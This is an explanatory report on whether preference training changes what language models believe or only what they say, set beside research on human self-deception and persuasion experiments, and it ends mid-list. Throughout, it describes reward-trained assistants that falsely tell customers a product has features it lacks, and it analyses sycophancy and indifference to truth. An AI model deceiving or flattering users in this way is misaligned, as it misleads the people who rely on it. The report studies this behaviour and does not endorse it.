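# Can preference training change what a language model believes, and not only what it says? The question and its parallels in human self-deception

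## What it means for a language model to believe a claim or only assert it

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of writing. They then train it on people's judgements of its answers, so that it gives more of the kind people like. This preference training makes models more useful, but it can also teach them to flatter users and to say convenient things that are false. Researchers usually suppose that such a model still holds the true belief and only asserts the false claim. The training might instead change the belief, in which case the model would be wrong but not insincere. Psychologists and philosophers have studied a similar possibility in people as self-deception, in which a person holds a false belief despite the evidence they have, because of a motive or a benefit.

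Suppose a shopping assistant is trained with rewards for customer satisfaction and has a table of product features that customers cannot see. A customer wants a phone with 5G. The table lists the cheapest phone as lacking 5G, but the assistant tells the customer that the phone supports it. The setting comes from a simulated marketplace that Liang, Hu and colleagues built for *RLHS* (2025) and used again in *Machine Bullshit* (2025).

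A model asserts a claim when it states the claim in its output. Belief is harder to define for a machine, so this report uses an operational definition. A model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim as true across tasks, when challenged, and in its internal representations, regardless of what it says when asked. A model that states a claim without treating it as true in these ways only asserts it.

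### What the training could have done

Suppose a warehouse manager now gives the same model the same table and asks it to pick a mobile plan to bundle with each phone. There is no customer to please, and a 5G plan is wasted on a phone without 5G.

The training may have caused only an assertion shift, changing what the model says to customers but not what it believes. In that case, the model still believes the phone lacks 5G, so in the warehouse it bundles the phone with a 4G plan, even though it tells customers the phone has 5G.

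If the model's belief has shifted, it bundles the 5G plan, and its mistakes elsewhere match what it told the customer, because both come from the same false belief. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next, while each prompt supplies its own table. Training on customer ratings is therefore unlikely to create a belief about one particular phone. It would more likely create a general expectation, such as that products have the features customers ask for. That expectation would have to be strong enough to override the entry in the table, which is easier to imagine when the table leaves the feature unspecified, as some of the marketplace's tables do, than when it clearly lists the phone as lacking 5G.

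An assistant can also become indifferent to truth, so that what it asserts no longer depends on what it believes. It tells customers that a phone has 5G whether or not it believes this. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such speech in humans bullshit, which is where the later paper gets its title. The warehouse task alone may not expose indifference, since the assistant can keep a correct belief and not use it when talking to customers. Detecting it requires comparing beliefs with assertions across many phones. An indifferent assistant's beliefs don't help predict what it will say, whereas some connection remains if it lies selectively, for instance only to customers who insist on 5G.

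If the customer had said "this one has 5G, doesn't it?" and the assistant had agreed, most researchers would call the reply sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate. Liang and colleagues describe sycophancy as insincere flattery and agreement, which assumes that the model doesn't believe what it says. A definition based only on behaviour is more useful here because it leaves open whether the model believes it.

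### How preference training works

Preference training is any training that makes a language model more likely to give responses that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the classic description of RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. Before the preference training, they trained the model to imitate answers that about 40 contractors had written.

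1. The model produces several responses to the same prompt. One might tell the customer that the cheap phone has 5G, and another that it does not and that a dearer phone does.
2. A person compares the responses and marks which is better. OpenAI collected such rankings for some 33,000 prompts.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
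4. An algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that responses with a high reward become more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons and go round again.

In the standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, is

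$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the false answer about 5G has a reward of 2 and the honest one has a reward of 0, the formula predicts that customers prefer the false answer about 88% of the time. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

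Every quantity in the formula is a function of text, and none represents what the language model believes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes reward models as returning one value for each piece of text. Two assistants that produce the same sentence therefore get the same reward, even if only one believes it. In the marketplace, another language model played the customer and chose between two interactions without access to the feature table. A judge with the table could have marked the false claim down, but only by checking the text against the table, which would not show whether the assistant believed the claim.

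Preference training can also make a model's answers more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. The effect depends heavily on what the judges like and what they can check. Training could also change the model's beliefs, even though the reward does not depend on them, because Step 4 alters weights that shape both the model's picture of the world and its manner of speaking.

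Preference training now comes between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), which describes it as largely a matter of style. If so, it should change how models talk more readily than what they believe. But this describes the method's main purpose, and we need measurements to find out what else it does.

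### Four ways to measure a belief

The cheapest method is a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask, outside the sales conversation, whether the phone supports 5G, and record the probability the model gives to each answer. Liang and colleagues measured belief this way, from the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. They then compared the beliefs with the assistant's claims in a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

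$$BI = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

In this formula, $p$ is the belief, from 0 to 1; $y$ is 1 when the assistant claims the statement is true and 0 when it claims it is false; and $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between them. The index is near 1 when claims are largely independent of beliefs and near 0 when the two are closely correlated, either because the model says what it believes (a correlation near +1) or because it systematically says the opposite (near −1). A shift in belief to match the claims would therefore look like sincerity on this index.

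The multiple-choice method is limited because its answers are themselves outputs of the trained model. If training has taught the model to say yes about product features, it may also say yes in the quiz without any change in belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers some reassurance. It estimated belief from a model's answers to many differently worded questions and found that, for the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of the full estimate, but much less for weak models. The study had models state the probability in words and did not read it from the tokens, so the result supports the multiple-choice method only indirectly.

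A probe uses the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) instead of its answer. Researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the true statements from the false ones by their activations. They can then apply the classifier to the claim "this phone supports 5G". In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained their classifier on 800 true and 800 false statements.

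It is hard to know what the classifier has learned to detect. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe testing an earlier probe that had looked impressive. Its data contained no negations, and when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

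The preceding conversation can also make a probe's reading unreliable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a "factual" direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 and then told the model that it was opposite day. After a few exchanges, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They refitted the probe to withstand this trick, but its scores still flipped during conversations about chakras or the model's own consciousness. The flip affected only questions on the conversation's topic, and general science questions kept roughly their old scores. A probe reading taken at the end of a long sales conversation could be misleading in the same way.

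The warehouse task is an example of a third method, which checks whether a model uses the claim in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a model they had trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Such tests are hard to pass by just repeating the claim. But a model can also act on an assumption it has merely agreed to. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the prompt, models used it in their work and then often dropped it under pressure.

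That is why researchers test whether a model maintains a claim when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues had the model assert a claim, replied that many experts disagree, and counted how often it maintained the claim. Slocum and colleagues had the model debate a second model over four turns. This method is flawed for the present question because preference training can itself teach a model to give way to the user, and a sycophantic model will retreat even from claims it believes. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to play historical figures, even these models' true statements survived the challenge only 65% of the time. We could conclude little from the shopping assistant's retreat on 5G without knowing how often it retreats when it is right.

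The two methods' results partly agree. In the same experiments, the models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, which is too weak for either test to replace the other.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. All four come in degrees.

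- **Accuracy.** On settled questions where the model ought to be right, the representation should mostly mark truths as true. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
- **Coherence.** It should be logically consistent and should survive rewording. If "the phone supports 5G" scores high, "the phone does not support 5G" should score low.
- **Uniformity.** The same representation should work across subjects, for phones as well as for cities and sums.
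- **Use.** The model should rely on it in working out what to output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes to match.

Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any list of settled facts the true claims are also the ones that are widely accepted and easy to verify online. Adding coherence does not exclude those other properties, because they are fairly coherent too. Uniformity is partly a convenience for the researcher, and there is some evidence against it, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Use is closest to what people ordinarily mean by belief, but it is also the hardest to check, because nobody has a full account of how a model arrives at its output.

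Two of the conditions, accuracy and use, need care when applied to the assistant. Accuracy seems to rule out false beliefs, which are what is in question here. Herrmann and Levinstein propose establishing the method on settled facts first and only then looking for systematic error. Use can hold in one task and fail in another. An indifferent assistant might rely on its representation of the 5G entry when it bundles phone plans and ignore it when it talks to customers.

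### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe language models as having beliefs. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training selects for with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they track the truth about many things as a by-product. Likewise, representing the world may make it easier for a system to predict text about it.

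*Are language models rational?* (2024) presents a more direct argument that models have beliefs. They seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper also notes that the argument has a gap, because people can learn facts from a system that merely stores information, such as an encyclopedia, without its internal states being beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder tested this question empirically. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They used 16 different prompts for each case, asking for a probability in some and a decision or a bet in others. They then tried to summarise a model's view of each case as a single number, inferred from some of its answers, and to use that number to predict its other answers. For highly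 capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief. That denial changes little for the question about preference training, because we can describe whether the model bundles the 5G plan without using the word "belief". The finding about weak models matters more, because the marketplace assistants were small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and it is less certain that models of that size have one stable belief.

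### The model and the character it plays

A language model can write the lines of a person who is wrong, so a belief expressed in its output may belong to the model or to the character it is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the model to an author and the assistant that users meet to a character. In their view, post-training mainly refines this character. To predict the effect of training on a response y to an input x, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

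Rewarding a model for saying that a phone has 5G, when the table shows it doesn't, could push the model towards playing either a dishonest seller, who knows the claim is false, or a careless one, who misread the table and believes it. Even when the model plays the careless seller, it may still represent the table correctly, as a novelist knows what a mistaken character does not.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for this gap between belief and assertion in models playing figures such as Darwin, who held views now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on examples of a character's talk moved the character's false beliefs up by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training, which includes DPO, moved them up by 0.12, and the model defended them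 62% of the time. So this kind of training can begin to affect the model's representation of truth. The effect is hard to attribute to DPO in particular, because the procedure also trains the model on self-descriptions written in character. The measurements also used a prompt that kept the model in its role, so part of the shift may reflect the character's beliefs rather than the model's. Lampinen and colleagues found that when a model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, its "factual" direction switched back and forth with the side it was playing, which they interpret as role-play.

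One way to tell whether a model believes a claim or only asserts it is to change the model's role. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models kept choosing a trained-in belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. This suggests that training on text can produce beliefs that outlast a single role, though the models were not trained on customer ratings. The equivalent test for the shopping assistant is to move it from selling to other work, such as in the warehouse, and ask about the phone again. It should drop a false belief that was only part of the selling role, but would keep one it actually holds in any other work the shop gives it.

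## The argument that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others

A human seller who wants to say that a phone has 5G when it doesn't can either lie or come to believe it. The false belief may lead the seller into mistakes elsewhere, such as buying the same phone for their own family. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested why natural selection might still favour it. In the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he argued that people keep some facts and motives out of their own awareness so that they do not betray their deceptions to others. If so, it would be naive to assume that selection always favours brains with a more accurate picture of the world.

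Trivers later described the puzzle behind this idea in an interview, Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception*. Selection had produced excellent organs of perception, so it was hard to see what anyone could gain by distorting the information that reached the conscious mind. The proposed answer was that the distortion helps people deceive others. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel published the full version of the argument 35 years after the foreword, in a long article printed with other researchers' commentaries and a reply. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) also proposed ways in which one mind could be both deceiver and deceived.

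### The premises

1. Deceit pays. A seller who convinces a customer that a phone has 5G makes a sale that the truth would have lost.
2. Because deceit harms its targets, selection favours people who can detect it.
3. Lying produces signs that a listener can detect.
4. Someone who believes the falsehood does not produce those signs.
5. People punish a sincere mistake less than a lie.

If all five hold, a person who comes to believe a useful falsehood will deceive others more successfully and at less risk than a liar. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception has a more general benefit. People who overrate themselves can display more confidence than the facts justify, and others respond well to confidence.

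The first two premises describe a contest that is common in nature and requires no intention on either side. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble those of the birds they exploit, and some of those birds have become better at rejecting foreign eggs. Trivers applied the same reasoning to the deceiver's own mind.

Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes three signs of lying that Trivers identified. Liars are nervous because they fear what will happen if they are caught. They try to control their nerves, which can make them seem rehearsed. Lying also takes mental effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth while inventing something plausible. The seller who believes in the 5G doesn't have to do either.

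But believing what one says does not remove every cause of nervousness. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents in which people tried to tell lies from truths, and found that speakers look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suggest that an honest person with a lot at stake can worry so much about being doubted that they look like the popular image of a liar. A self-deceived seller who badly needs the sale could have the same problem.

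People probably punish lies more than mistakes. Bond and DePaulo cite a survey in which college students rated 555 words for personality traits, and being a liar was rated the least desirable. The House of Lords made a similar distinction in *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's directors had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent that it never fully obtained. The court held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they had said.

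### When a false belief pays more than a lie

A small model shows how these premises combine. Let $V$ be what the speaker gains if the listener accepts the falsehood, and $F$ the penalty if the listener detects it. Listeners catch a liar with probability $d_L$ and a self-deceiver with probability $d_S$. The self-deceiver also pays a cost $C$ for having a false belief, which covers every bad decision that follows from it. On average the liar receives

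$$U_L = (1-d_L)V - d_L F$$

and the self-deceiver receives

$$U_S = (1-d_S)V - d_S F - C$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that self-deception pays more than lying when

$$(d_L - d_S)(V + F) > C$$

The gain and the penalty appear added together because a speaker who escapes detection keeps the one and avoids the other.

Bond and DePaulo's figures give rough estimates of the probabilities. Listeners judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be deceptive. If a self-deceiver looks exactly like someone telling the truth, then $d_L$ is 0.47 and $d_S$ is 0.39. This is an assumption, since the experiments compared deliberate lies with true statements and did not measure self-deceivers.

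If the seller gains 10 from the sale and loses 20 when detected, the benefit of self-deception over lying is 0.08 × 30, or 2.4. The seller does better by lying if the false belief would lead to losses of more than 2.4 in other decisions.

Lower punishment for sincere error changes the result considerably. If $F_L$ is the penalty for a lie and $F_S$ the penalty for a sincere mistake, the condition becomes

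$$(d_L - d_S)(V + F_L) + d_S(F_L - F_S) > C$$

With a penalty of 10 for sincere mistakes, the second term adds 0.39 × 10, or 3.9, and the total benefit rises to 6.3. Most of that benefit now comes from leniency rather than better concealment.

| Speaker | Chance of detection | Penalty | Average payoff before the cost of a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 47% | 20 | −4.1 |
| Self-deceiver, same penalty | 39% | 20 | −1.7 |
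| Self-deceiver, half the penalty | 39% | 10 | 2.2 |

The inequality leaves out how lying and self-deception compare with honesty. If a seller who makes no false claim receives 0, then with a penalty of 20 both the liar and the self-deceiver would do better to stay honest, although the self-deceiver loses less than the liar. With the lighter penalty, self-deception beats honesty too, provided that the false belief reduces the payoff by less than 2.2. That limit is much stricter than 6.3, and it determines whether selection would favour self-deception over telling the truth.

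Leniency would help even if liars showed no signs, because it applies after the listener discovers the falsehood. A customer who takes the phone home will find out that it has no 5G, however sincere the seller looked in the shop. The more often facts come out, the less a convincing manner helps and the more it matters whether the seller can honestly say "I thought it did". A liar can say that too, so the advantage lasts only as long as other people can tell, from the seller's manner or from what the seller did at the time, that the mistake was real.

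### Whether people detect lies well enough

Several commentators on von Hippel and Trivers's article questioned how well people detect lies. Listeners in Bond and DePaulo's analysis classified 54% of statements correctly overall, when guessing would have given 50%. If people are that bad at catching liars, selection is unlikely to favour a defence against detection that has disadvantages of its own. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whose work Bond and DePaulo review, says people fail to spot lies partly because evolution prepared them poorly for it, which directly contradicts the premise that selection sharpened detection.

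Von Hippel and Trivers answered that laboratory studies understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. The lies in these studies are usually trivial, so the liar has little to be nervous about, and the listener often cannot ask questions or does not know the speaker. In the passage that Scientific American quotes, Trivers makes the related point that listeners cannot compare a stranger's behaviour with how that person normally behaves. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the two people already knew each other, whereas our ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, so the 54% figure does not settle how well our ancestors could detect lies.

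In the model, greater accuracy makes self-deception much more beneficial. When half of all statements are lies, the gap between $d_L$ and $d_S$ is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%. Friends who were right 60% of the time would have a gap of 20 percentage points, and the benefit of self-deception would rise from 2.4 to 6 even without leniency. But Bond and DePaulo excluded friends, so their results don't show whether friends do any better. Knowing someone better might also mean trusting them more, and Bond and DePaulo found that people tend to regard those they are talking to as honest.

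The experiments fit poorly with another possible reply, that detection looks weak because deceivers have already adapted to it, partly through self-deception. The participants knew they were lying, because the researchers had asked them to, and they still mostly escaped detection. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined several sets of studies and found that listeners are limited mainly by a scarcity of good signs of lying, rather than by relying on the wrong ones. At least for minor lies, then, people can deceive others quite well while knowing the truth.

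The proportion of lies also matters, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines it in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, but lies are presumably less common in ordinary conversation. If one statement in ten were a lie and listeners judged as they did in the laboratory, only about 12% of the statements they judged deceptive would be lies. A listener who punished everyone with a shifty manner would mostly punish honest people. Sensible listeners would punish heavily only when they had other evidence, which again makes leniency towards sincere mistakes more important to Trivers's argument than looking convincing.

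The effect on detection may still be large enough for selection to act on. A small advantage repeated over thousands of conversations can matter if it exceeds the repeated harm from the false belief. But nobody has measured that harm, or how much self-deception reduces detection, in the conditions in which humans evolved.

### Whether confidence needs belief

If the benefit comes from appearing confident, a person might get it without believing anything false. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in a commentary on the article. He accepted that a false belief could help when an audience is trying to detect deception. But when the supposed benefit is motivation, he said, it would be better to change the rule for when to act than to corrupt the information the rule uses. A person who should take more risks can accept less favourable odds and still know what the odds are.

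Von Hippel and Trivers's main argument is less exposed to this criticism, because it is about deceiving other people. They argue that a person who feigns confidence has to keep up the act, which requires the effort and produces the signs of control that self-deception is meant to remove. But Bond and DePaulo describe most everyday lies as causing little anxiety or guilt, and say that liars see them as something more innocent than lies. Someone who lies that easily has less to gain from believing what they say.

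David Dunning, another psychologist, proposed in a separate commentary that people may deceive others better by not caring about the truth, an indifference that Frankfurt called bullshit. An indifferent seller isn't hiding a belief that the claim is false, so listeners may catch them no more often than they catch a self-deceiver. But the seller can check the specifications when choosing a phone for their own family, and so avoids most of the cost $C$.

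In the model, the self-deceiver's remaining advantage over this seller is lower punishment. Suppose listeners detect both 39% of the time and punish indifference as severely as lying. If the penalty is 20 for indifference and 10 for self-deception, self-deception is better only if the harm from the false belief is less than 3.9. *Derry v Peek* offers some support for treating indifference like lying, because the judges counted a false statement made recklessly, without caring whether it was true, as fraud. People may be more forgiving of indifference in daily life. Dunning's proposal seems a serious competitor to Trivers's, because it explains how people could deceive smoothly and confidently with less harm to themselves and without a false belief.

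### Whether a self-deceiver still knows the truth

Pinker also objected that self-deception requires more than an inaccurate belief, because the same mind must hold both an accurate and an inaccurate representation. Von Hippel and Trivers describe several ways this could happen, such as an unconscious memory that differs from the conscious one or an automatic reaction that conflicts with a considered opinion. But they replied that two representations are not necessary, because a person can also avoid learning an unwelcome truth.

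Philosophers had disagreed about the same question for decades. If self-deception works like deceiving someone else, one person must believe both the truth, as the deceiver, and the falsehood, as the victim. A plan to fool oneself also seems bound to fail if one knows about the plan.

Donald Davidson accepted much of this description. In *Deception and Division* (1985), he described Carlos, who has failed a driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos has good reason to think he will fail again, but the thought is painful, so he dwells on favourable signs, such as knowing the examiner, and comes to believe that he will pass. Davidson thought the belief that he will probably fail causes Carlos to form the opposite belief, then remains and sustains it. Carlos can hold both because a boundary in his mind keeps them apart. Davidson meant only that Carlos never brings the two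 beliefs together, not that there is a second person inside him.

Alfred Mele thought that most cases were simpler. Mele's standard example is Sid, who is in love with Roz. When Roz turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get. He need never have believed that Roz does not love him. His wish affects how he reads each piece of evidence as it arrives, and so he reaches the pleasant conclusion directly. Mele proposed conditions that are together sufficient for entering self-deception:

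- The belief that the person acquires is false.
- The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
- This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way and not through some freak chain of events.
- The evidence that the person has at the time supports the opposite conclusion more strongly.

An experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, published in 1992, shows how such a bias can work. They gave students a strip of ordinary paper, which never changed colour, and said it tested saliva for an enzyme deficiency. Students told that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result than those told it meant good news. They only had to demand more evidence for bad news than for good, without knowing the unwelcome answer and then hiding it from themselves.

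Evidence for Davidson's kind of divided mind is harder to find. In a 1979 experiment, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some failed to recognise their own voice, yet showed the skin response that people normally have when they hear themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people both believed and disbelieved that the voice was theirs. Mele replied in *Real Self-Deception* (1997) that a bodily reaction to a familiar sound does not amount to a belief about whose voice it is. Researchers who probe a language model's activations face the same difficulty in deciding whether they have found a belief.

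Neither philosopher has to be right about every case. Some people who deny a partner's affair take care never to come home early, which is hard to explain unless they suspect the truth. Mele can say that suspicion is enough to explain it, without a settled belief. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much someone must know to avoid the truth this way, and partly about which cases count as self-deception.

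Under Trivers's argument, the two kinds of self-deception have different disadvantages. A seller who still has the truth stored may be able to use it when buying for the family, so the harm $C$ is low, but the stored truth may also show in the seller's behaviour and raise $d_S$. A seller who never learned the truth can't reveal it, but also can't avoid the mistakes that come from not knowing it. Selection might favour either kind, depending on how well listeners detect hidden knowledge and how harmful the mistakes are.

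### Other explanations of self-deception

For a long time, no one tested Trivers's idea experimentally. Von Hippel and a fellow researcher told Scientific American that few psychologists knew of the theory, and that most thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people flatter themselves. Economists have since worked out such explanations in detail, and these explanations don't depend on deceiving anyone else.

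In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who slightly overrates their chances gets that enjoyment at once but loses out later through worse decisions. Near the best decision, a small error does little harm, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, while the pleasure grows in direct proportion to the optimism. A little optimism therefore nearly always does more good than harm. This is a convincing account of what makes people feel better off, but it does not by itself explain why such minds evolved, since selection favors survival and reproduction, not pleasure.

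In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole describe how a false belief can motivate people who weigh immediate effort too heavily against later rewards. Suppose a task takes effort worth 4 today and has a 60% chance of bringing a reward worth 10 later. The expected reward is 6, so a person planning ahead would want to do the task. But if they count later rewards at only 60% of their value when the day comes, the task seems worth 3.6 and they put it off. Someone who believes the chance is 80% will value it at 4.8 and get to work. The false belief corrects for their impatience, and selection could favour the resulting gain. Pinker's objection applies here, since less impatience would achieve the same thing with no false belief. Bénabou and Tirole can reply that people must work around the impatience they have.

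Error management theory starts from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. If mistaking a stick for a snake does 1 unit of harm and mistaking a snake for a stick does 99, it makes sense to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle used this reasoning in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006) to explain a range of human biases, some optimistic and some fearful. It accounts for fearful errors, which we wouldn't expect if biases served to comfort people or help them persuade others. But it most directly explains biased action. A person can jump away from a stick while thinking it is almost certainly a stick, so the theory needs a further reason for the belief itself to be wrong. Shifting the belief may be easier for the brain than calculating the harms separately each time.

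Some philosophers also explain beliefs by their effects on an audience, but give the audience a different role. Eric Funkhouser argued in *Beliefs as Signals* (2017) that a belief can show other people something about its holder, such as loyalty to a group. Daniel Williams developed a similar view in *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021), arguing that people tend towards beliefs that others reward when being wrong does them little personal harm. For example, a voter's opinion about trade has almost no effect on trade policy but can affect their friendships. $C$ is then close to zero, so even a small social benefit is enough to satisfy the inequality.

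The signalling account is close to Trivers's view, and both can be true. Trivers's seller wants the customer to believe that the phone has 5G, whereas a person who signals loyalty wants others to believe in that loyalty and may not care whether outsiders accept the group's doctrine. An implausible doctrine may even be the better signal, because few outsiders would adopt it. The signalling account also doesn't depend on hidden deceit, since the loyalty can be real even when the belief that expresses it is false.

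Self-deception with no audience is the hardest case for all social explanations. In a study of cholesterol screening that von Hippel and Trivers cite, Robert Croyle and colleagues (2006) found that the people with the worst results were the most likely to remember them later as healthier than they were. These people had no obvious audience to persuade, and a person who forgets a high reading may fail to get treatment. A simpler explanation is that remembering a better result is comforting. A defender of Trivers could answer that health affects how others see someone as a partner or ally, or that a habit that evolved for dealing with others also operates in private. Both answers are possible, but if defenders use them freely, the theory becomes difficult to refute.

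The explanations predict different effects of an audience. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, giving them a reason to persuade someone should make their private beliefs more favourable to their case, and that change should make them more convincing. Later laboratory and field studies set out to test these predictions. If people deceive themselves only for comfort, an audience should make little difference unless it also changes what they would like to be true.

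## Experiments on whether people persuade themselves in order to persuade others

Trivers predicts that having a reason to persuade others changes what people privately believe, and that this change makes them more persuasive. These predictions need separate tests because the first could be true without the second. Someone who spends an hour thinking up reasons to buy a phone may overlook the reasons not to, whether or not this helps them sell it.

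Testing either prediction requires measuring what people privately believe, since they may exaggerate to impress an audience. Several recent experiments therefore collect beliefs confidentially and pay participants for accuracy, so that participants can expect to lose money if they exaggerate.

### Overconfidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. They then told a random half that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then stated privately how likely they thought they were to be in the top two, and answering honestly gave them the best chance of winning €3.

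Half of the participants were in the top two, so a well-calibrated group would have averaged 50%. Those expecting an interview averaged 62.0% and the others 57.8%. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant if one person in the second group, who answered 5%, is excluded. But a follow-up with 400 new participants found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the effect is probably real, though small.

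Participants gave these answers before they argued for anything, so arguing cannot have changed their minds, although some may have begun rehearsing in their heads. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or appearing consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for these, and only suggestive evidence for the motive to persuade.

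### Choosing what to find out

People can also reach a convenient belief by controlling what they learn. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017), which Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes. They asked 306 online participants to write a speech about a fictional man, Mark, and offered a bonus if it was effective. Some had to present Mark as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest however they saw him. Before writing, all of them watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. In one version, Mark first recycled and returned a wallet, and later made catcalls and punched a friend. The other version showed the bad behaviour first.

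Participants who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner when the good videos came first. They also formed a better opinion of him, and other people found their essays more convincing. Von Hippel said that the results of this one study fit every step of Trivers's theory. But the researchers randomly assigned only the goal and the order of the videos, and the opinions followed from what people chose to watch. Someone who stops after the wallet video has a better opinion of Mark, but also has an easier essay to write because they haven't seen the punch and don't have to leave it out. The essay might be more convincing for that reason alone.

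In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their score, with a bonus for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first, without knowing that an essay would follow. The essay-first group estimated 0.65 more correct answers than the other group, although both had done about equally well.

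Before the first task, some participants could choose ten of their answers to check. In the essay-first group, 80% of the chosen answers turned out to be right, compared with 67% in the other group. The essay-first group had answered about 80% of the whole test correctly, so their sample was representative and not evidence of a search for good news. The other group, who were aiming for accuracy, scored lower because they checked more of the answers they had got wrong. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay-first group did choose a flattering sample, about 12 percentage points better than their overall results.

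Online, both groups underestimated their scores, the accuracy-first group by 1.4 answers and the essay-first group by 0.6, so the wish to persuade moved the average estimate closer to the truth. But it moved estimates of rank further from the truth. The essay-first group thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, and the accuracy-first group 70%. An incentive to persuade can thus raise people's confidence without making them self-deceived in Mele's sense, which requires the belief to be false.

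### Debaters with a side drawn by lot

Competitive debating provides a stronger test because the organisers assign sides at random as part of the normal rules. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debates covered 19 motions, on subjects such as breaking up technology companies and paying for geoengineering. Debaters learned the motion and their side just before each debate, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They filled in one survey after preparing but before the debate began, and another after the hour-long debate but before they heard who had won.

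The surveys included three main measures:

- **Facts.** Debaters judged how likely it was that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area.
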